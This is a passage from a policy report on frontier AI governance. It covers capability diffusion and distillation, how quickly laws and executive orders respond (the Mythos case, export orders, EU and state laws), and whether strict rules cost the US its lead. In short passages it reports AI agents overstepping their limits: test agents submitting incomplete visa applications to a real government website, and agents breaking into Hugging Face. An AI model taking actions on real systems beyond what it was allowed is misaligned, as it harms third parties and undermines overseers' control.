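### Why capabilities spread

Open-weight developers keep up with far less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. Followers can make up part of the difference in several ways.

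The compute needed to train a model to a given level falls quickly. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on the Epoch index, close to the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25. If these estimates are right, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 in under six months with about an eleventh of the compute. The estimate for Kimi K2.5 is also below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and far below the American thresholds, so a law that relies on these thresholds alone would not cover it. The hardware needed to run a model of a given level shrinks too. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

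Followers also learn from published methods, from researchers they hire from competitors, and from the fact that something works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several competitors built reasoning models within months, some with much less compute. But even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months for a training run, and in practice it would also need time for experiments. Copying alone is therefore unlikely to produce lags much shorter than those Epoch AI measures.

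A faster method is distillation, in which a follower asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. DeepSeek did this openly with its own model R1, which solved 79.8% of the problems on a mathematics test. A somewhat smaller model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%, and a very small one scored 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) can be enough to transfer much of R1's ability. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of distilling its models, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

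Epoch AI thinks distillation probably cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Distilled models often do well on the tests they were trained for and worse on everything else. Reasoning across many kinds of task also requires large-scale trial and error, which a follower still has to spend compute on. More importantly for governments, a follower can only distill a model it can use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April and released a related model to the public in June, so imitators had little to copy for the first two months. This may be one reason nobody matched Mythos Preview quickly, and it suggests that a restricted release can lengthen the lag as well as give defenders early access.

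Someone who stole a model's weights would get its full capability without paying for a training run, possibly before the developer released it, so the diffusion lag could be zero or even negative. The lags of several months that evaluators have measured look like the result of imitation, since a stolen model would suddenly match the best closed one. But a stolen model that was kept secret would not appear in these measurements, so a government worried about a foreign intelligence service rather than a public download can't rely on them.

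AI-accelerated research could lengthen or shorten the lag. In April, Epoch AI described the gains from it as noticeable at most, but expected that to change within a few years and perhaps widen the lead of companies with the most computing power. METR's estimate suggests that the change has come sooner, at least at Anthropic. The leading companies will accelerate alone if they keep their best research models to themselves, unless followers can rent or build models that are nearly as useful. In July, Kimi K3 already matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run faster. Even if the lag stays at six months, once a leading developer doubles its pace, its followers will be behind by as much progress as it used to make in a year.

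## How long governments take to act, and what makes them faster

Open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, according to the best measurements. Only one of the six main laws that cover general-purpose AI went from proposal to enforcement within that time, and a Chinese government agency wrote it without a vote in any legislature.

### From proposal to penalties

The last column gives the months from each law's proposal to its adoption, its entry into force and the first date officials could penalize a company.

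| Law | Proposed | Adopted | In force | First penalties | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | August 2026 | 37 / 39 / 63 |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | 37 / 39 / 79 |
| China's generative AI measures | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 | 3 / 4 / 4 |
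| South Korea's AI Basic Act | May 2024 | December 2024 | January 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest | 7 / 20 / 32 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 9 / 12 / 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 9 / 22 / 22 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed by early June 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 1 / 7 / 7, from passage |

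The Illinois figures leave out the drafting and debate, so they understate the total time. Some of the other laws also took longer than their starting dates suggest. SB 53 took a year, but its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had introduced the much stricter SB 1047 in February 2024. The governor vetoed that bill and commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025, according to CSIS. California took 23 months if the count starts with SB 1047. South Korea's parliament had let earlier AI bills lapse before it passed the Basic Act in seven months.

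China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, gave the public a month to comment, and had rules in force by mid-August. It already ran a registry of algorithms that the new rules could use. Even so, the rules took effect 258 days (about eight and a half months) after ChatGPT's release. The EU gained enforcement powers over the companies that make such models 44 months after that release.

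Debate accounts for only part of the delay. The EU spent 26 of its 63 months waiting after adoption, New York will have spent 13 of 22, and South Korea at least 25 of 32. Legislators could shorten these grace periods without any new institution or legal device, but companies would have less time to learn what the law requires, and agencies would have less time to hire enforcement staff.

Governments can loosen a law faster than they can make one. The European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025, and six months later, in May 2026, lawmakers reached a deal to delay them by 16 months.

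### The Mythos case, day by day

Governments reacted directly to Claude Mythos Preview, so it allows a closer look at response time than laws of this kind, which were not responses to a single model. Day 0 is April 7, when Anthropic announced the model.

The first practical response did not require a law or an order. CAISI, the US government's testing center, already had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and by early May it had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House was also considering a much stronger measure, which Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared to the approval process for new drugs, the National Law Review reported.

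The result was a draft order for a voluntary review, and the White House invited company leaders to a signing on May 21, day 44. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the leaders were already in the air. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had called President Trump that morning. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke with Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

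Trump signed a revised version 12 days later, on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The order rules out any mandatory license. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the 30 days come before the first release to selected outsiders, which may happen well before the public launch.

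The length of that window had been in dispute. The May draft allowed 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). For Mythos Preview, a 30-day window before April 7 would have opened on March 8, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model. A 90-day window starting on the first day of internal use would have lasted until May 25. That would have kept the model from Anthropic's partners for another 48 days, a period in which they were in fact using it to find serious software flaws. A longer review gives officials more time to understand a model, but it can delay people who would use it for defense.

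The government issued its compulsory export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after choosing a voluntary approach. It also influenced other releases before the framework existed. On June 26, a second developer limited its new model to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

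Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that, according to a White House official, the government had finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. Officials went through it with companies on August 4 but did not plan to publish it. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quoted Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not govern such an important technology. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

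Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended briefings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they said the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This lets the government test finished safeguards but gives it less of the early warning the order was meant to provide.

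Europe's progress was slower. By May 12 the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times but had no access to Mythos, The Parliament Magazine reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. After another meeting in San Francisco on May 29, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides still had to settle the terms, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, though some outlets called the offer an agreement. Anthropic had told the Commission that it needed permission from the US government, which generally opposed sharing the model with other governments, according to sources cited by PPC Land. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that the Commission did not confirm until September 10 that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the June successor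 to the model that had caused the alarm.

A lag of four to seven months from the announcement would have ended between August 7 and November 7.

| Day | Date in 2026–27 | Step | Compared with a lag of 4 to 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | May 21 | White House abandons the signing | Within it |
| 56 | June 2 | Trump signs the executive order | Within it |
| 66 | June 12 | Export order takes effect | Within it |
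| 116 | August 1 | Voluntary framework due | Six days before the short end |
| 156 | September 10 | Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 | After the short end, before the long end |
| 180 | October 4 | Trump creates a task force on AI policy | After the short end, before the long end |
| 300 | February 1 | Task force's report due | Nearly three months after the long end |

### What the comparison can show

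An alarmed executive branch can act within the lag, the time a capability takes to spread, but a legislature that starts from nothing almost certainly can't. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took 63 months, which is between nine and 16 times the lag, and California's SB 53 took about two to three times the lag.

But adopting a measure before open-weight models catch up doesn't mean that it worked. The American framework excludes open-weight models, so it would not have stopped a developer from matching Mythos and publishing the result. ENISA's access may help European officials advise hospitals and power companies, but those organizations needed the advice early enough to patch their systems before an open-weight model caught up.

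The lag is also uncertain, because evaluators measured four to seven months on models that came out before Mythos Preview, and no open-weight model had matched it overall by October. ENISA may therefore have had more time than the table implies. But Anthropic announced the danger prominently, which gave governments a clear first sign. Officials would have started later if the developer had said little or if nobody had tested the model's most dangerous ability.

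The comparison is most misleading for statutes. A law that took five years to pass does not need another five years for each new model, so the delay matters mainly for the first danger the law is meant to address. After that, the speed of the response depends on how quickly officials can apply and update the law.

### Delegated thresholds and codes of practice

Legislatures can let officials change a law's details. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can amend the compute threshold for systemic risk through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. That is much faster than the 37 months the law itself took. Officials can also designate individual models as posing systemic risk. They had not yet done so in mid-May, and it would have achieved little before August, when they could start enforcing the duties that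 apply to such models.

California considered a weaker version of the European procedure. An early draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers began to pose catastrophic risks, but legislators would have had to pass a new law to bring those developers under the rules. CSIS describes this approach as much slower than the European one but more democratic. Legislators dropped it, and the signed law instead has a state department recommend new definitions every year.

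Without delegation, legislators may write a statute around the latest surprise. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a special tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing, probably because DeepSeek's R1 had drawn attention in January 2025. CSIS notes that a small, powerful model made in some other way could have fallen outside that tier. Legislators removed it before the law was final.

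The June order delegates the most. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered, using a classified test of hacking ability that officials can change without telling the public. A developer has to ask whether its model is covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments. The centers already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, so the added delay might be modest.

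Codes of practice speed up the next step, which is turning a general duty into instructions. Nearly a thousand people helped draft the EU's code for general-purpose models, starting in autumn 2024. It was due in May 2025 but appeared in July, three weeks before the duties took effect, which left companies little time to adjust. Ten months is still quick for a detailed technical document with so many contributors.

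The drawback of the code of practice is its doubtful mandate. The AI Act doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators, but the code does, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Industry groups complained that the drafters had gone beyond the law. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the drafting groups, replied that companies should not grade their own homework. He is probably right about evaluation, but elected legislators had not settled the question, and any company that dislikes the requirement can decline to sign the code.

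A code can be agreed even faster if it contains little. On September 29, six companies signed a one-page White House accord after a meeting with Trump. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board oversight committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the accord sets no penalties and says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to antitrust claims. Private plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

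### Evaluators and reporting deadlines

A standing evaluation body saves the time needed to hire experts, build secure facilities and agree on confidentiality. CAISI could test Fable 5's original safeguards and their replacements during the 18 days of the export order because it had worked with Anthropic for nearly two years. ENISA had to negotiate secure access first, and Mythos took five months from announcement to testing, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, took about a week.

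Preparation explains only part of that difference. OpenAI had been more willing to share its models from the start, and by September the Commission could demand access by law. Still, the arrangements for handling a dangerous model already existed, so nobody had to design them again.

An evaluator can become a bottleneck. Neil Chilson, a policy researcher quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein, pointed out that companies recently released six models in three months. At that rate, CAISI would have about six models under review at any time if each review took 90 days, and two if each took 30. A government that wants long reviews therefore has to pay for several teams or examine only the models most likely to be dangerous.

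Officials who help choose early users can also favor some companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know who the "trusted partners" were. A software company left off the list might learn about flaws in its products later than its competitors do.

Reporting deadlines help officials learn of problems sooner. California and Illinois usually allow 15 days, but only 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code has a wider set of deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Shorter deadlines for worse incidents make sense, although the first report will often be wrong about the cause.

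A reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed an incident or doesn't have to report it. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. State laws on frontier AI focus on catastrophic harm, so they probably don't cover unfinished visa forms. The forms are still useful evidence that the company's tests were reaching real websites. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force that Trump created in October, cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. A broader reporting duty would reveal more near misses, but it would also overwhelm officials with minor reports unless someone had time to sort them.

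### Emergency orders and expiry dates

Governments act fastest when they issue an order under a power they already have. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the Commerce Department's June letter to the company arrived at 5:21 p.m., took effect at once and gave no details of the security concern.

Mayer Brown explains why the legal basis was shaky. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners everywhere. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had told companies in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked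 that power. An American company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The evidence was also thin, by Anthropic's account. The company found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5, and that every model it tested could write the one working attack in the report. Anthropic had a strong interest in ending the order, but if those tests are right, the government was withdrawing a model over an ability already available in other models.

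The order led Anthropic to make the product safer with a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It is doubtful that this was worth cutting off all of Fable 5's customers for 18 days. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

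An expiry date limits the damage from a hasty decision, because officials have to justify the measure again to keep it. American export law has a temporary category for newly identified technologies, and the law firm Mayer Brown suggests using it for AI models. Controls in that category lapse after a year unless the Commerce Department renews them or writes a permanent rule. In January 2020 the department used the category for AI software that analyzes satellite images, and it renewed the control a year later.

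Legislators can come to renew rules out of habit, or let a useful rule expire while they are busy with something else. Negotiators may also drop a promised expiry date, as they did with the three-year limit on federal preemption.

### Changes of course in Washington

American policy since January 2025 shows how easily a president can undo a predecessor's executive order. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months later. More than 16 months after that, the June 2026 order set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models before release.

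The changes became more frequent after Mythos. Between early May and mid-October 2026, the administration considered compulsory approval, chose voluntary review, and issued and then lifted a compulsory order against one company. It then endorsed what Trump called "self-policing" and began to consider mandatory incident reports. Each step may have been a reasonable reaction to events, but together they gave developers little idea what the government would require of their next model.

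Agencies can also be slow to carry out an order that was signed quickly. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws within 90 days. The department hadn't finished by late May, more than two months after the deadline, according to the National Law Review.

The ability to reverse a decision is sometimes an advantage. The export order did limited damage because officials could lift it once they had examined the evidence. The same ban in a statute might have lasted months. But frequent reversals do much more harm to things that take years to build, such as a team of evaluators or a reporting channel that companies trust. Experts won't move to a testing center if it could be closed under the next president or after a phone call.

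Speed also affects who gets a say. A few influential people stopped the May order in less than a day. Most people affected by the August framework can't read it, so they can't object to its definitions or judge whether officials follow it. On May 26, 17 days before the export order, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without a settled process, the White House would improvise and overreach in a crisis.

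Slower procedures also produce mistakes. The EU debated its high-risk rules for three years, then postponed them before most of them applied. California's legislature passed SB 1047 after months of argument, and the governor vetoed it. But these procedures left outsiders much more to learn from than a secret framework does, because they produced public texts and recorded objections. California's drafters used these when they wrote SB 53.

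### Duties already in force when a model appears

Speed and legitimacy conflict most when a government starts writing rules only after it has become alarmed, because its response time then includes drafting and any grace period. For the EU's rules on general-purpose models, drafting and adoption took 37 months, and the wait for enforcement powers took another 26. Neither delay applies to the next model the law covers. Officials can also debate rules written in advance in public before anyone knows which company they will inconvenience.

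When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the developer's duties already applied, but the European Commission couldn't yet enforce them, so it had to ask for access. By the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the Commission's enforcement powers had taken effect on a date set two years earlier, and nobody had to propose a new law.

The export order falls between the two. It relied on an old statute, so drafting took little time, but Congress had not clearly meant the statute for this purpose, and the dispute moved from the legislature to the courts. A suspension power written for AI, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, could be used just as quickly without leaving judges to decide whether using a chatbot is an export.

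A law can take effect in time and still impose only weak duties. SB 53 had applied to large California developers for three months when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but no California official could have used it to delay the release. New York's and Illinois's laws will have the same limitation.

Standing duties also cover only the dangers someone thought to include. The classified tests in the June order measure hacking ability. If the next alarming model helps people make biological weapons, the NSA's tests won't flag it, and the government will have to rely on what developers choose to share with CAISI or start writing new rules.

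## Whether strict rules drive developers abroad or give away the lead

Legislators who want stronger duties than SB 53 imposes face two objections. One is that developers will leave. The App Association's *Antitrust at a Crossroads* warns that capital and talent will move to friendlier countries if the United States copies Europe's approach to regulating technology. The other is that developers will stay but fall behind foreign rivals. *Who Regulates AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, argues that fragmented rules at home mean losing ground abroad. Both organizations speak for businesses that would bear the cost of the rules, but their objections still deserve answers. Each needs its own answer, because a rule can slow down a company that never moves.

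### What a developer would have to move

A company's legal seat is the easiest part of it to move. Tesla moved its seat from Delaware to Texas in 2024 without moving a factory. But moving the seat only helps a company escape a law that depends on where the seat is. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer might cover any company with American customers, so to be sure of escaping it, a developer would have to give up the American market as well as move abroad. If it kept its American customers, moving would mainly protect it from inspections.

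Capital is nearly as mobile, though federal rules restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. Researchers are less mobile because they have homes and families in California, and anyone who didn't want to leave could join a competitor nearby. A security order may do more to drive foreign researchers away than a law requiring developers to publish a safety framework would. The June export order barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from the company's best models.

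Computing power is the hardest to move. To host a developer of OpenAI's size, a country would need computing power equal to more than a million H100 chips and the electricity to run it. Even a willing country might take one to two years to get a gigawatt data center running. The US government is also making it easier to build at home. President Trump signed a law on December 3 that speeds up federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects and limits lawsuits against them, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*.

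Since November 19, American law has required a license to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exemption for buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States. A developer that moved its headquarters abroad to avoid American rules would lose that exemption. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a license, except in deals that involve only certain preapproved entities, so a developer that moved to Abu Dhabi might still need the American government's permission to get chips.

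The Gulf states are the most likely alternative because they have money and energy. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI remains in the United States, but a foreign data center gives a developer somewhere to send a training run. A law that covered only training on American soil would encourage developers to train abroad. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering the company instead, so the law would still apply if it trained its models in another country.

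Model weights are easy to move because they can be copied over a network. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of certain weights, but the government never enforced it, and the November rule formally repeals it.

### What companies have done so far

Some AI companies have moved abroad. Manus, a Chinese start-up that built AI agents on other companies' models, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. It did not train frontier models or have a large data center to leave behind, so its move is weak evidence that OpenAI or Google would relocate.

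Large companies have more often responded to strict rules by withholding a product than by moving a laboratory. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note in *AI regulation* (2025) that Google and Meta pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws. Apple and Meta have also delayed AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. In these cases the companies gave up customers for a while and kept developing at home. Withheld products are a greater concern for jurisdictions that mainly use AI than for those that develop it, such as California.

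SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco. This is only weak evidence that stricter laws wouldn't drive developers abroad, because developers already did much of what SB 53 requires, and a company that wanted to leave would need longer than eleven months.

Lancieri and colleagues treat regulation as a game with several moves. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or step up enforcement, for example by applying its law abroad. A company that finds this too expensive can leave the market. Companies are more likely to comply when evasion costs more than compliance, or when they expect the government to get tougher.

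When many governments regulate AI, they face a trade-off. If they tolerate differences between their laws, companies can take advantage of the weakest ones, but if every country insists on its own rules, companies have to build separate products and lose economies of scale. Lancieri and colleagues expected countries to insist on control over computing power and training data while cooperating selectively in other areas. Their model has no numbers, so it can't be used to estimate how strict a rule must be before a company leaves.

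They also argue that companies play governments off against each other to weaken the rules, and that Mistral partly succeeded in the EU. If that is right, a threat to leave may do more damage than leaving, because legislators can't easily tell whether a company is bluffing. Legislators should be more willing to resist such threats if they know how hard it is to move a developer's computing power.

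In 2025 Lancieri and colleagues thought deregulation might attract companies to the United States, and cited a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and three states have since passed frontier AI laws. Even so, few places would offer an American developer looser rules along with enough electricity and reliable access to chips. The risk of relocation is therefore a weak objection to reporting duties and audits. It would be a more serious objection to strict licensing or a long pause, if Congress adopted either, because companies would gain much more by leaving.

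### How long a lead would last

Suppose the leading country is *L* months ahead and a rule slows its progress by a fraction *s*, while its rivals keep their pace. The leader loses *s* months of its lead every month, so after *t* months

remaining lead = *L* − *st*,

which reaches zero when *t* = *L*/*s*.

Estimates of the American lead over China vary. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reports that the broadest comparison put Moonshot's Kimi K3 four to five months behind, while a Commerce Department analysis put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. The table shows how many months different leads would last.

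| Slowdown | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| 25% | 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 50% | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 100% (a full halt) | 4 | 7 | 8 |

A seven-month lead would last almost six years under a 10% slowdown, but only seven months under a halt. For the lead to last the three years in Christiano's warning, the slowdown would have to stay below 7/36, or about 19%.

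If officials took a month to review each model and the developer kept working on the next one in the meantime, every release would come out a month late. The lead in released models would fall from seven months to six and stay there, rather than shrinking further with each new model, as it would under a lasting slowdown.

A suspension could use up more of the American lead. The FRONTIER Act's provisional and final orders could together last about four and a half months, nearly two-thirds of a seven-month lead if they stopped all American development. But an order against one developer would leave the others free to continue, so the national lead would shrink only to that of the next-best American company.

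### Copying and acceleration

The simple formula assumes that rivals' progress doesn't depend on the leader's. In fact followers copy some of what the leader does. If a fraction *c* of their progress depends on the leader's, then slowing the leader by *s* also slows them by *cs*, and the lead lasts

*L* / (*s*(1 − *c*)).

If *c* is one half, a seven-month lead would last 28 months under a 50% slowdown instead of 14. Nobody knows the value of *c*, and it would probably fall as the followers caught up, because they would have less to copy. A rule that delays a release could lengthen the lead, because it also delays the copying.

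The formula also assumes that everyone would progress at the same pace without the rule. By scaling01's estimates, Anthropic was improving almost twice as fast as Moonshot on the Epoch index in July. At those rates, a rule could slow Anthropic by up to 45% before Moonshot began to catch up. If the rule halved Anthropic's pace, Moonshot would take about six years to close an eight-point gap. But on the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models were already catching up without any new rule. The same law can therefore appear to give away very little of the lead or a great deal of it, depending on the index used.

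AI-accelerated research could make even a short delay matter a lot. Suppose every developer's research output doubles on the same schedule, and the leader is seven months ahead. If doubling takes a year, the leader produces 1.5 times as much research as its rival, and losing a month of the lead reduces this to 1.4 times. If doubling takes three months, the leader produces five times as much, and losing a month reduces this to four times. That worries people who think the first country to automate AI research will pull away from everyone else. However, checking a new model before using it to build the next one would also be most valuable when progress is very fast.

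### What the case for a lead depends on

The AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) broke the second objection into parts in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*. The first is how much a rule would slow American developers relative to foreign ones. That depends on how far the leading companies already do what the rule requires, whether the United States could apply it abroad, and how much American progress helps China. Stein-Perlman thought it very unlikely that China would follow American rules voluntarily.

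The current state laws probably cost the leading developers little. None of them requires official approval before a release. Suppose compliance takes 50 full-time employees who cost $500,000 a year each, or $25 million in total. That would be less than 1% of the development budget of a company at the FRONTIER Act's highest spending threshold, $10 billion over three years. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for the heavier state duties, it would be 5% of revenue. A fixed cost is therefore a larger burden for a smaller developer trying to catch up than for the leaders.

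Stein-Perlman noted that if a law is cheap to follow because developers already do what it requires, it won't slow them down, but it won't make them much safer either. Such a law can still bring careless companies up to the same standard and keep careful ones from lowering theirs. A law that requires expensive new safety work could do more good, but the objection that strict rules give away the lead applies mainly to such laws.

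The post then considers how bad losing ground would be. Stein-Perlman thought that the leading American developers were a lot safer than the leading Chinese ones, and that this mattered more than which country controlled powerful AI. The evidence since then is mixed. GLM-5.2 was far more willing than Claude to help with hacking in SaferAI's tests, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. American developers seem better at preventing misuse by customers, but this doesn't prove that they are better at controlling their most capable unreleased models.

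Congress might repeal a rule if the lead began to disappear. Saving the lead for later might also be wiser, when systems are more dangerous and a few extra months of safety work would matter more. That only works if the government will act later, which Stein-Perlman treated as an open question. A lead could also help diplomacy. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the United States could agree on an AI safety protocol with China only because it was ahead.

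Stein-Perlman concluded that the government should avoid slowing the leading developers much, but should adopt measures that don't affect their speed, such as incident reporting and clear liability for harm. It should also slow foreign progress through export controls, better security and limits on sharing weights. Evidence that foreign developers were further behind, or that American ones were less safe than they seemed, would change that conclusion. The July break-in is some evidence that American developers are less safe.

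### Using chip controls to protect the lead

Export controls are meant to slow rivals. If they do so by a fraction *k*, the lead lasts *L*/(*s* − *k*), and it never runs out if *k* is at least as large as *s*. With a seven-month lead and a rule that slows American developers by 25%, controls that slow China by 15% would make the lead last 70 months instead of 28. Chip controls could therefore let a government adopt stricter safety rules at home without losing its lead sooner.

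American policy has changed too often for anyone to count on that effect. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A January rule required sellers to show that the exports would not reduce supply to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory had tested the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026).

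By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 879,000 chips, including AMD's equivalent of the H200, to Chinese buyers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. If each chip had about the computing power of one H100, they would have increased China's estimated computing power at the end of 2025 by more than 40%. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, doubted that the department had done a serious security review. Nvidia said the approval process had taken more than half a year and came with strict conditions, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

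Few of the chips seem to have arrived. Lau and colleagues found that none had shipped by May, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August, after Beijing began approving imports case by case. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. The American approvals are better evidence that American policy can change sharply than that China gained much computing power.

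### Rented chips and the November rule

Chinese companies could also use better chips without importing them. A 2023 rule barred exporting advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not clearly cover renting out the chips' computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how data centers in Southeast Asia then began to fill with American chips.

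The November rule closes much of this route. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit also covers both groups of linked data centers and chips already installed abroad, if the operator of those chips starts renting them to such customers. Data centers already serving these customers have 90 days, until February 17, to get a license.

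The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 750 of them would take more than seven months to train a model like Kimi K2.5 and over ten years to reach 10^26 operations. A Chinese developer could still rent smaller groups of chips at unconnected sites, which would be awkward for a large training run but much less so for small experiments or serving customers.

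Within days, the rule led Moonshot to cancel a $150 million contract for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and suspend talks on other deals, Korea JoongAng Daily reported. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the restrictions would set back companies across China.

Its legal basis is open to the same doubt as the June export order's. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department's export control bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The bureau now maintains that renting computing power to Chinese companies was already illegal under the 2023 rule. If a court disagreed, the rule might have no force until Congress acted.

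### Megaspeed and the pending bills

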